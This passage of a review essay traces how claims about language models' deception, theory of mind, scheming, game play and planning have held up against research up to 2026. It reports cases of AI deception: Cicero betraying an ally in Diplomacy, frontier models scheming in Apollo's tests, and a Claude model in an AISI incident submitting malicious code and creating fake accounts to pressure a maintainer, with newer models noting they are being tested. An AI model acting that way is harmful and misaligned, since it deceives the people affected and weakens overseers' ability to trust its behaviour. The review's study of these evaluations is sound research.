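These results reveal little about whether models tend to deceive, as Hagendorff acknowledged. He did try a version with no burglar and no goal, in which someone just wants to look at the expensive item. The two models misled that person 17% of the time on average. After a prompt that encouraged ruthless, self-interested thinking, GPT-4's rate rose from under 1% to 60% with the rooms and from 23% to 91% with the boxes. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the main tasks state who knows what and give the model a goal that calls for deception, so they can't show that a deceptive goal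 arose in the model itself. This is a good objection to alarming readings of Hagendorff's paper, but the claim that models cannot deceive is still false if a model deceives on request.

Later researchers mostly assumed that models had the basic ability to deceive. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) used a similar burglar scenario to test a method for making models more honest, which requires models that already deceive. Mistral-7B, a small open model, did better than chance only when the prompt let it write before answering. *BeHonest* (2024) used the task to measure how readily models lie, and *BEDA* (2025) made it harder by adding conditions, such as a burglar who had looked inside one of the containers a few hours earlier.

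By 2026, researchers could study deception in small models without instructing them to deceive. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes five settings in which deception is advantageous, including a bluffing game, investment advice and selling a car. Four open reasoning models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, all gave deceptive answers in these settings. The dataset contains equal numbers of honest and deceptive runs by design, so it doesn't show how often such models deceive.

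An unprompted falsehood could still be a mistake. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) checks for this by sometimes having the other player move before the model sends its message. A lie can't benefit the model in that case, so a model that lies strategically should lie less often, while a confused model should make false statements at about the same rate.

### Tracking what other people believe

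To deceive someone on purpose, a system has to keep track of what that person believes. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other minds "theory of mind", and they often test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one story, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Ann moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally doesn't know about the move will expect her to look in the basket.

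In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022), Sap, Le Bras and colleagues gave GPT-3 a large set of such stories. It correctly answered 90–100% of the questions about where objects were, but at best 60% of those about where people thought the objects were, with two options to choose from. Larger versions of GPT-3 did only slightly better than smaller ones, and providing more than four worked examples hardly helped. Sap and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 lacked this kind of social intelligence "out-of-the box" and that scale alone was probably not the best way to achieve it.

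Within months, Kosinski (2023) reported nearly the opposite in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. He gave language models 40 false-belief tasks. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds do.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) replied to Kosinski by making small changes to his stories. In one of the originals, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly completed the story by saying that she believes the bag contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read, and even when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. An accidental double space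 in one prompt also changed the model's answer, which led Ullman to correct an earlier version of his paper.

Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score. In his analogy, a machine that gets a hundred simple multiplications right and then completely fails on 213 × 261 probably memorized the answers. The analogy is fair, but his evidence was narrow. All eight variations came from two of the 40 tasks, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025).

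Kosinski's final paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used a much stricter test. Each false-belief story came with three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, plus reversed versions of all four, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and older models solved none. GPT-4 solved 75%, which matched six-year-olds. The stricter test overturned much of the earlier positive result for GPT-3, so Sap and colleagues seem to have been right about the model they tested. However, their result held for the best models for less than a year. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* later compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people and found that it performed at or above their level on false beliefs.

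But GPT-4 still failed on the transparent container. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out why by changing one detail of the story at a time. GPT-4 was right 20% of the time on the basic version, and replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference. Adding that the character looks at the container raised its score to 40%, and adding that she also "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%. Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container knows what is in it.

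This explains where the model's reasoning failed, but it is only a partial defense. The added words nearly state what the character believes, and working out what people know from what they can see is a large part of theory of mind.

The best recent retest is *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), which used new stories based on seven of Ullman's alterations so that models couldn't rely on having seen the originals in training. Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini got most of the stories right for five of the seven alterations. On those five, Claude scored 100% with reasoning switched on and 70% with it off. Because the rest of the model stayed the same, this is unusually clean evidence that reasoning before answering helps. The same models also did well on stories about double bluffs, which need the kind of thinking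 GPT-4 failed at in the second-order burglar task. GPT-5 explained all of them correctly, although Claude and R1 each lost some points.

All four models failed almost completely on the other two alterations. In one, the containers are transparent. In the other, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is out Lin moves it onto a suitcase, where he should see it as soon as he returns. The models answered that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the difference from the classic story is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. The question's wording may also explain some of the failures, since asking where someone "will look for" an object suggests that they haven't spotted it yet. Giving people the same stories would help settle this.

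Ullman's claim that trivial changes break these models therefore no longer holds for most of the changes he tried, but it still holds for two. This evidence comes from only two new stories for each kind of change. Researchers still disagree about what the successes mean. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point out that some people use "theory of mind" to mean matching human answers, while others mean reaching those answers the way humans do. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, want testers to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, as researchers do when they test animals.

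Studies of models' internals suggest a mixed answer. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found parts of a model that track mismatches between a representation, such as a belief or an outdated photograph, and the current state of the world. van Duijn and colleagues describe evidence that models represent a character's belief separately from the facts of the story, but that irrelevant changes to the prompt disturb the representation of the belief much more than that of the facts.

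For claims about deception, whether a model matches human answers matters more than how it does so, because a false belief does the same harm however the model produced it. The method still matters because a fragile one is more likely to fail in unfamiliar situations.

### Two assessments of Cicero

Meta built the AI system Cicero to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and usually betray each other. A planning program chooses its moves, and a language model writes messages based on them. Meta said it had trained Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful", which was a claim about its tendency to deceive.

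Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the transcripts of Meta's own games and found counterexamples. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they could attack. A change of plans cannot explain this, since Cicero made the deal with Germany before its promise to England. In another game, a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, and it later said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This was false, but it may have been an imitation of human players' chat rather than a means of winning.

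*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. The researchers ran 24 games in which two to four people played alongside copies of Cicero. Cicero won 20 of them, but the researchers found it less deceptive and less persuasive than the humans. They recorded the moves every player intended to make before each round of negotiation, so that they could compare these intentions with what players promised and what they did. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to humans, while humans did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other and 1.2% of those to Cicero. Cicero's attempts to talk a human into a different move succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for humans.

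The two papers are compatible, because a system can deceive while doing so less often or less skillfully than a human opponent. Park and colleagues asked whether Cicero deceives at all, and one clear case is enough to show that it does. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked how it compares with people, which requires counting cases.

The finding about deception is weaker than the one about persuasion. Only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real, and breaking a promise isn't always deceptive. The difference between Cicero and humans also nearly disappears per game instead of per message. Cicero sent about twice as many messages as a human player, so each copy of Cicero had about 1.3 flagged messages per game and each human about 1.4. Neither rate measures skill at deception, since a good liar may lie rarely.

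Cicero's low success at persuasion is better evidence of limited skill, though its opponents had reasons to distrust it. They knew that bots were playing and became fairly good at identifying them. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. The result also covers only one system, from 2022. Keller and Eisenmann cite a later system, built on GPT-4, that won as often as humans when playing the deceptive role in the party game Werewolf.

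### Can models scheme?

Safety researchers worry most about scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal by deceiving the people responsible for it. Developers began publishing statements about this ability in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

In August 2024, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o included an assessment by Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. Apollo found that GPT-4o could reason well about other people's beliefs when answering questions, but not when acting as an agent, and concluded that it was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Apollo thus treated success on written false-belief questions as weak evidence that a model can deceive in practice, which seems right.

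Five weeks later, the system card for OpenAI's o1-preview reported Apollo's view that the model had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming in pursuit of a goal given in its prompt. Apollo still believed that it could not scheme in ways that would lead to catastrophe, but added that the tests could not definitively rule this out. In December, Apollo published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen et al., 2024). Five of the six models tested, all but GPT-4o, schemed in at least one scenario, and o1 kept up its deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions. The August statement therefore held up for GPT-4o, the model it described, but was wrong within weeks if read as a claim about AI in general.

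Later claims about what models could not do concerned how well they could scheme. In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* that no model they tested had worrying levels of the skills needed to cause severe harm by scheming. This doesn't contradict Apollo's results, because a model can attempt a simple scheme without being skilled enough to carry out a dangerous one undetected.

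A similar claim was still being made in late 2026, but with less confidence. In October, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's statement that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the statement was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

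The same month, the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an account of a test that had gone wrong in July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, running with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

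Fake accounts fit the usual definition of deception well, since they work only if the target believes real people are behind them. They are weaker evidence of scheming, because a model can deceive an outsider to get a task done without having a hidden goal. The model does not seem to have misunderstood the situation. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behavior in the replays may not carry over to real use.

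## What became of the claims that models play strategy games badly?

A game has a winner and a fixed set of legal moves, so testers can score it without human raters and can tell a bad move from an illegal one. In 2024, researchers used two game benchmarks to argue that language models were poor at strategic reasoning.

### Two claims from 2024

In *GTBENCH*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several open models play ten simple games. In most of them, the opponent was Monte Carlo tree search, a standard program that simulates many continuations (here 1,000) and picks the move that tends to turn out best. Each pair of players played 50 matches, and each side moved first in half of them.

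The score is the model's total points minus its opponent's, divided by the sum of both. In a win-or-lose game, a win earns one point and a draw half a point, so a model that wins 30 of 50 matches and loses the other 20 scores (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. A model that loses every match scores −1.

Every model scored −1 against the search program in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Nim and Breakthrough, four games with no luck or hidden information, even with step-by-step prompting. This is a very poor result, because anyone who plays tic-tac-toe correctly can force a draw, and even a few draws would have raised the score. Duan and colleagues reviewed GPT-4's mistakes by hand and found that it most often made a sensible plan but then chose a move that didn't carry it out.

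In most of the games with luck, hidden information or simultaneous choices, the models scored close to 0 (a tie), and GPT-4 beat the search program at a three-card version of poker. Duan and colleagues called the models competitive in such games. But luck decides many of these matches, which brings any two players' scores closer to a tie, so 50 matches are a weak test of skill.

*GAMEBENCH* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) used nine games without published strategy guides, so that models couldn't rely on advice in their training text. It rated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against a human baseline and a player that picks moves at random. The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a rating β such that player i beats player j with probability e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ). The last column below applies this formula to the published ratings.

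| Player | Rating | Implied chance of beating the random player |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.76 | 91% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step prompt | 0.16 | 66% |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step prompt | 0.06 | 64% |
| GPT-4 with planning software | −0.10 | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.48 | 50% |
| GPT-4 | −0.89 | 40% |

The finding that GPT-4 plays worse than random is weaker than it sounds. Costarelli and colleagues attribute most of it to one game, Sea Battle, and concede that their method penalizes a single bad game too heavily. Their scores show that GPT-4 did even worse in another game, Air, Land, Sea, where it lost every match. But in the same paper, a step-by-step prompt raised GPT-4 well above random play.

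The human data are also limited, with average scores for only five of the nine games and few matches in each. People did better than the models overall, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The best later evidence on both claims comes from other games, especially chess. Chess is the same kind of game as those in which the GTBench models lost every match, but it is far harder.

### Chess and the form of the question

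In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which continues a text instead of answering in a chat. Users found that it played chess respectably when given the record of a game in standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", to continue. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) cites early reports of surprising chess skill in language models, but notes that these often relied on completing game records or on other idealized prompts.

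An independent list, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, puts old and new models on one scale by having them play each other and chess programs of known strength. On such scales, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%, with a draw counting as half a win. A bot that plays random legal moves has a rating of 400. These are some of the ratings from November 2026:

| Model (reasoning setting) | Released | Rating | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
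|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Nov 2022 | −500 | 299 | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 6 | 204 | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Sep 2023 | 1643 | 118 | 99.6% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1334 | 27 | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | Nov 2025 | 1963 | 51 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | Dec 2025 | 1072 | 62 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (medium) | Feb 2026 | 2037 | 60 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | Apr 2026 | 378 | 38 | 97.2% |
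| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Sep 2026 | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | Nov 2026 | 1867 | 11 | 98.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is still the highest-rated chess player among models that answer without reasoning first, more than three years after its release. The chat version of GPT-3.5 shares the bottom of the list. The gap can't be attributed to format alone, because the two models also differ in their post-training. But GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct could already play chess in 2023, and anyone who tested only that year's chat models would have concluded that language models hardly could.

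Kolasani and colleagues provide cleaner evidence about format because they kept the model fixed. In their standard test, the model has to request the board and the list of legal moves through separate commands before it moves. OpenAI's o4-mini, on its low reasoning setting, scored 73.3% against a random player, with draws counting as half. When the prompt supplied the board and the legal moves directly, it scored 96.7%. Replacing the board diagram with a one-line text code for the position raised o4-mini's score from 73.3% to 95.0%. Grok 3 Mini gained 10 points from the first change and under 2 from the second. Each figure comes from only 30 games, but o4-mini's gain is too large to be noise alone.

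In the same test, models without built-in reasoning beat a random player in only 0.7% of games, but that figure mostly measures whether a model can follow the test's protocol. The models lost 71.9% of games by failing to give a valid command or move within the allowed attempts, while the random player checkmated them in only 2.8%. Most of the rest were draws, some of them because the test stops a game after 100 moves. The models' chess was also weak. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, blundered on 31% of its moves, against 4% for o4-mini on its medium setting.

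*ChessArena* (2025) contains a more extreme case. In one mode, 51.1% of o3's answers were in the wrong format, while only 1.6% were illegal moves. In a "blindfold" mode, 7.4% were in the wrong format. Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small model adapted to chess, made illegal moves 30.7% of the time when it wasn't given a list of legal moves and 0.2% when it was.

### Chess ratings up to 2026

A rating means little without its scale and test conditions. Kolasani and colleagues rated o3, on its low setting, at 758 on a scale based on the site Chess.com. On the Lichess-style list, o3 is at 1334 and Gemini 4 Carbon is at 2243. Comparing the 758 with the 2243 would greatly exaggerate the progress made in the 19 months between the two models. The gain within the Lichess-style list is about 900 points, or 700 if one uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rating is based on many more games.

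Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, launched Game Arena with Google DeepMind in August 2025. Models played from text alone, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal, and each pair met more than 40 times. According to an announcement quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, the models played chess "not very well atm". Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that o3 won all three of its matches 4–0 in the opening exhibition, including the final against Grok.

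Six months later, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in both chess and the newly added game Werewolf, as Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. In Werewolf, villagers try to work out through conversation which players are secretly werewolves. The models play only each other, so the rankings don't measure how well they would play against people.

In September 2025, *ChessArena* ranked every model it tested, including o3, below Maia-1100, a chess program built to play like a weak amateur. Gemini 3 Pro, released two months later, is rated 335 points above Maia-1100 on the Lichess-style list, and also above Maia-1900, which imitates much stronger amateurs. In December, Kolasani and colleagues described the best reasoning models as weak players, but that description was already out of date.

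The claim that language models play chess badly is therefore overturned, and so is GTBench's broader conclusion that they are not competitive in games without luck or hidden information. This does not overturn GTBench's narrower result, on four small games against a near-perfect opponent. In tic-tac-toe, one of the four, a model can at best draw against perfect play.

Newer models did not always play better, however. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, has ratings between 378 and 523 across its four reasoning settings, about the same as the random bot and far below the older GPT-5.2. A tester who tried only OpenAI's latest model that spring could have accurately reported that a frontier model played chess no better than a bot making random moves, even though Google had released one rated above 2000 two months earlier. The list gives no reason for GPT-5.5's low ratings.

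Illegal moves have become rare but haven't disappeared. A 40-move game would include about five illegal attempts at GPT-4's rate, compared with about one in every five such games at GPT-6 Astra's rate. A person who knows the rules seldom tries an illegal move, so the model is probably wrong about where the pieces are.

Chess puzzles were a harder test for models than whole games. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has 100 computer-generated positions, each with a single best move. At its release in December 2025, no frontier model had scored 40%. Of five human players who tried a 20-puzzle sample, the best two scored 75% and the other three scored between 40% and 50%. In October 2026, an outside audit found that several versions of Claude often reached their token limit before answering. Epoch fixed this and reran the models, and the scores stayed broadly similar. The low scores of 2025 therefore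 mostly reflected the models' ability rather than the token limit, though the comparison with people includes only five players and doesn't cover the models of late 2026.

### Diplomacy with a better description of the board

Cicero, whose deceptions in Diplomacy came up earlier, needed special training and a separate planning program to play the game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness meant to let ordinary language models play without either. It turns the map into text. For each unit, it lists the neighboring territories and who controls them, the nearest enemy units, the nearest supply centers the player could capture (these decide who wins), and the shortest path to each. It also lists every legal move, keeps a private diary for the model, and prompts the model again when an order is invalid.

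With this description, even models with 24 billion parameters could finish games, but they played timidly. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold, or stay put, 58.9% of the time. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times, each time pushing harder for attack, and the last version included the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE". Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, went from winning 3 games in 10 to 9 in 10. If the prompts had made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

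This is good evidence that the results with the first prompt understated how well Devstral-Small could do in that setting, but not that the model is good at Diplomacy. It always played France, against fixed opponents that were also small models. If those opponents kept the original instructions, they were probably just as passive, which would make constant attack work far better than it would against people. The new prompt also supplied the key strategic idea, which was to attack, so the wins show that the model can carry out a strategy but not that it could have come up with one.

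Training a model on the game can improve its play more than prompting can. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to choose orders one unit at a time, because a single turn can offer more than 10⁶⁴ combinations. The model beat Cicero in the version of Diplomacy without messages, using an estimated 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. This overturns any claim that language models can't compete at Diplomacy's strategy, and targeted post-training is the clear cause. The result doesn't show how well they negotiate with people.

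### Unfamiliar games and long ones

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

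The model was the same in both setups, so the 30-point gap comes from the software around it. But the rise from under 1% to 70.3% happened on the standard setup, so most of the change came from newer models. The 100% score shows that a system built on Astra can solve these games, which overturns the March claim. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models, and on it Claude Fable 5.2 did better than Astra, with 79%.

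In long video games, it is harder to tell how much of a result is due to the model and how much to its harness. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three gym badges in Pokémon Red, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet had never left the house where the game begins. That May, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, an independent developer's harness read the game's memory and translated the screen into text, because the model struggled to use the raw image. The harness also gave Gemini specialized helpers for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles. Gemini's run disproved the idea that no system built on a language model could finish such a game, but it doesn't show that Gemini played better than Claude, which had a different harness.

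NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels and permanent death, was much harder. In *BALROG*, a 2024 benchmark, Paglieri and colleagues found that the best model averaged less than 2% progress through the game. This result described the models of 2024 fairly, but given the change on ARC-AGI-3, it would be a mistake to apply it to those of late 2026.

### Where specialized programs still win

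Game Arena added poker in February 2026, with a tournament among the eight top-ranked models. Like its chess rankings, the tournament can only show how the models compare with each other. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) instead had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em against a superhuman program. They measured results in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands and used a statistical correction to remove most of the luck.

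At poker, GPT-4 lost 136.2 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice as much as a player who folds whenever possible (64.6). GPT-4o did about as well as folding. GPT-5.3, the best model, lost 16, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4. None of the models had a calculator or other tools. Slumbot, which won the last annual computer poker championship in 2018, lost 19.4 to the same company's program in 2022. GPT-5.3 therefore lost at about the same rate as a former champion, so the claim that models remain far below the superhuman program is less harsh than it sounds.

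In another respect, the test makes the models look better than they are. The program plays a fixed strategy close to a Nash equilibrium, one that no opponent can beat on average, and doesn't adapt to its opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses badly to one who notices the pattern. GPT-5.3 is similarly predictable. Before the shared cards appear, it reraises only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold whenever it does. It also misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for example by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. Provost and colleagues conclude that the models are probably easy to exploit, though they didn't test this.

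The claim that language models without tools lose to the best specialized programs still stands in both chess and poker. The newest models in the poker evidence are from March 2026. The gap is much wider in chess. Chessdom reported in 2025 that the chess program Stockfish had passed 3700 Elo, and no language model comes close, even allowing for the difference between that scale and the Lichess one. The restriction to models without tools matters because a model that can run software could run Stockfish.

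## What became of the claims that models cannot plan or carry out long tasks?

Repairing a bug or booking a trip can take dozens of actions, and one wrong action can ruin the result. Unlike a chess player, the person doing this work doesn't have a short list of legal moves to choose from. Researchers have tested models on this kind of work with agentic tasks, and with planning tests in which the model writes out every step before any step is carried out.

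*WebArena*, a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues released in July 2023, tests AI agents on 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including an online shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. In one task, the agent must find a route that visits all of Pittsburgh's art museums with as little driving as possible, and record the order in a specified code repository.

The harness sends the model this request and a text description of the current page, with every link and button numbered. The model replies with a single action, such as clicking on item 42. The harness carries it out in a browser and sends back the new page. To succeed, the model has to look up the museums in an encyclopedia, compare routes on a map and edit a file in the repository. The run ends when the model reports that it has finished or reaches 30 actions. A program then opens the repository and checks the file's contents.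 A model that finds the right route but saves it in the wrong place gets no credit.

This all-or-nothing grading makes a long task much harder than any of its steps. If a model takes the right action 98% of the time and can't undo its mistakes, it completes a 50-step task about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). At 99.5% per step, it succeeds about 78% of the time. Scores can rise quickly once models become slightly more reliable, or once they learn to notice and fix their errors.

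### Stacking blocks

The best-known claim that models cannot plan came from Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University. Starting in 2022, they tested language models on Blocksworld, a puzzle that planning researchers have used for decades. The solver has to find a series of moves that turns one arrangement of stacked blocks into another, moving one block at a time and only when nothing is on top of it. A program simulates the moves to check whether the plan works.

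*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3 and BLOOM, an open model, on easy puzzles with at most five blocks. Most had a solution of eight steps or fewer. People solved 78% of the puzzles in a preliminary test, but both models did poorly. When the researchers replaced the worked example in the prompt, the best version of GPT-3 did much worse on puzzles it had previously solved, which suggests that it relied heavily on that example.

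*PlanBench* (2022), the team's benchmark, includes a disguised version of the puzzles with the same logic but misleading names. Picking up a block becomes "attack", for example, and unstacking one becomes "feast". The new names don't affect a conventional planning program, which ignores what words mean, but a model that depends on having read about stacks of blocks should do much worse.

Models solved these shares of the puzzles, according to the team's papers from 2023 and 2024. Only the first two models saw a worked example in the prompt.

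| Model | Plain puzzles | Disguised puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT-3 | 6.8% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

Based on early results, *PlanBench* called language models "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change", but only "as of right now". Other researchers were less careful to limit their claims to the models of the time. *What's the Plan?* (2024) concluded from its experiments that language models lack essential abilities to search and to model the world, and called this a fundamental issue.

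Some failures came from the prompt. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) found that models given PlanBench's original prompt often got the blocks' starting positions wrong, and had them briefly summarize those positions before planning. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's results by changing "My plan is as follows" to a more specific request for plain text. But the prompt's wording can't explain most of the pattern. Llama solved nearly two-thirds of the plain puzzles and almost none of the disguised ones, so it could evidently follow the format but couldn't plan without familiar words.

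In September 2024, a little over two years after the first claim, OpenAI's o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, far exceeded the human baseline on the plain puzzles. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it themselves and promptly reported the improvement, but they also found that it solved only about 24% of puzzles with 6 to 20 blocks that needed at least 20 steps.

### Against the planning programs

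In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a far harder test, using eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including block stacking, package delivery and the box-pushing game Sokoban. They generated 45 new tasks of each kind so that models could not have seen the answers in training. Some block puzzles had as many as 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan.

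The comparison included LAMA, a standard planning program, and Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks in 2023. Each had 30 minutes per task. Corrêa and colleagues disguised the tasks by replacing every name with a random string. These are the numbers of tasks solved, out of 360, including results that they added in 2026:

| System | Plain tasks | Disguised tasks |
|---|---|---|
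| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

All the models received the same prompt, with two worked examples and a checklist of common mistakes, so the rise from 0 to 245 can be explained by newer models but not by better prompting. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably did so much better than GPT-4.1 because it was trained on problems that require reasoning. That is plausible, though only OpenAI could test it.

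Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu overall, but a different selection of problems could easily have reversed the result. Gemini did better on four of the eight kinds of problem and worse on the other four. Its biggest leads were in Childsnack (44 tasks to 23), which is about making and serving sandwiches, and Spanner (45 to 30), both of which involve repetitive patterns of actions. In Rovers, which is about planning the work of planetary vehicles, it solved 16 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. It is fairer to describe Gemini as about as good as the best planning programs than as better.

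The disguised tasks are the best evidence that the model isn't just remembering solutions. Gemini's written reasoning often identified the puzzle behind the random names, but only for four of the eight kinds, so Corrêa and colleagues checked whether it did worse on the other four. Disguising the tasks led it to solve seven fewer in total among the kinds it recognized and also seven fewer among the kinds it never recognized, although it had solved more tasks of the unrecognized kinds to begin with.

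Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 matched LAMA, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 43 fewer tasks than LAMA. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) incorrectly cites them as showing that both models had matched it.

Kambhampati has answered such results by narrowing his claim. In a 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, he and his colleagues argued that language models cannot plan or check plans on their own, but can usefully propose plans for an outside program to check. After o1 appeared, his group began to distinguish language models from "large reasoning models". They said the reasoning models had made a major advance but were still unreliable and expensive, and could not guarantee a correct plan. In 2025 the group also argued that the text these models write before answering isn't really reasoning. In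 their experiments, small models trained on irrelevant intermediate steps solved mazes about as well as models trained on correct ones.

The distinction between the two kinds of model has some support. GPT-4.1, which answers without a long stretch of reasoning first, solved no disguised tasks at all. But it rescues the original claim only by removing from it the models that people now use, and someone who had relied on the claim in 2023 to predict what AI could do by 2026 would have been badly wrong. The argument about intermediate text may be right, but it concerns how a model finds a plan, not whether the plan works. (A related dispute, over Apple's 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, was largely about how that test was set up.)

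Kambhampati's point about guarantees still stands, and Corrêa and colleagues accept that a model may produce an invalid plan or miss one that exists. They used the checking program only to grade finished plans, so the results do show planning without outside help, but a plan still needs checking before anyone relies on it. Corrêa and colleagues also expect conventional programs to keep a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan, which they did not test. Language models also need far more hardware. A planning program typically solves a task within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run.

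The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore overturned, on the original puzzles in 2024 and on much harder ones in 2025.

### Websites, desktops, code and travel

Four agentic benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 led to similar claims about practical work. Their first scores were all very low.

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | People | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 10.6%, July 2023 | 78.2% | 67.3%, March 2026, revised version |
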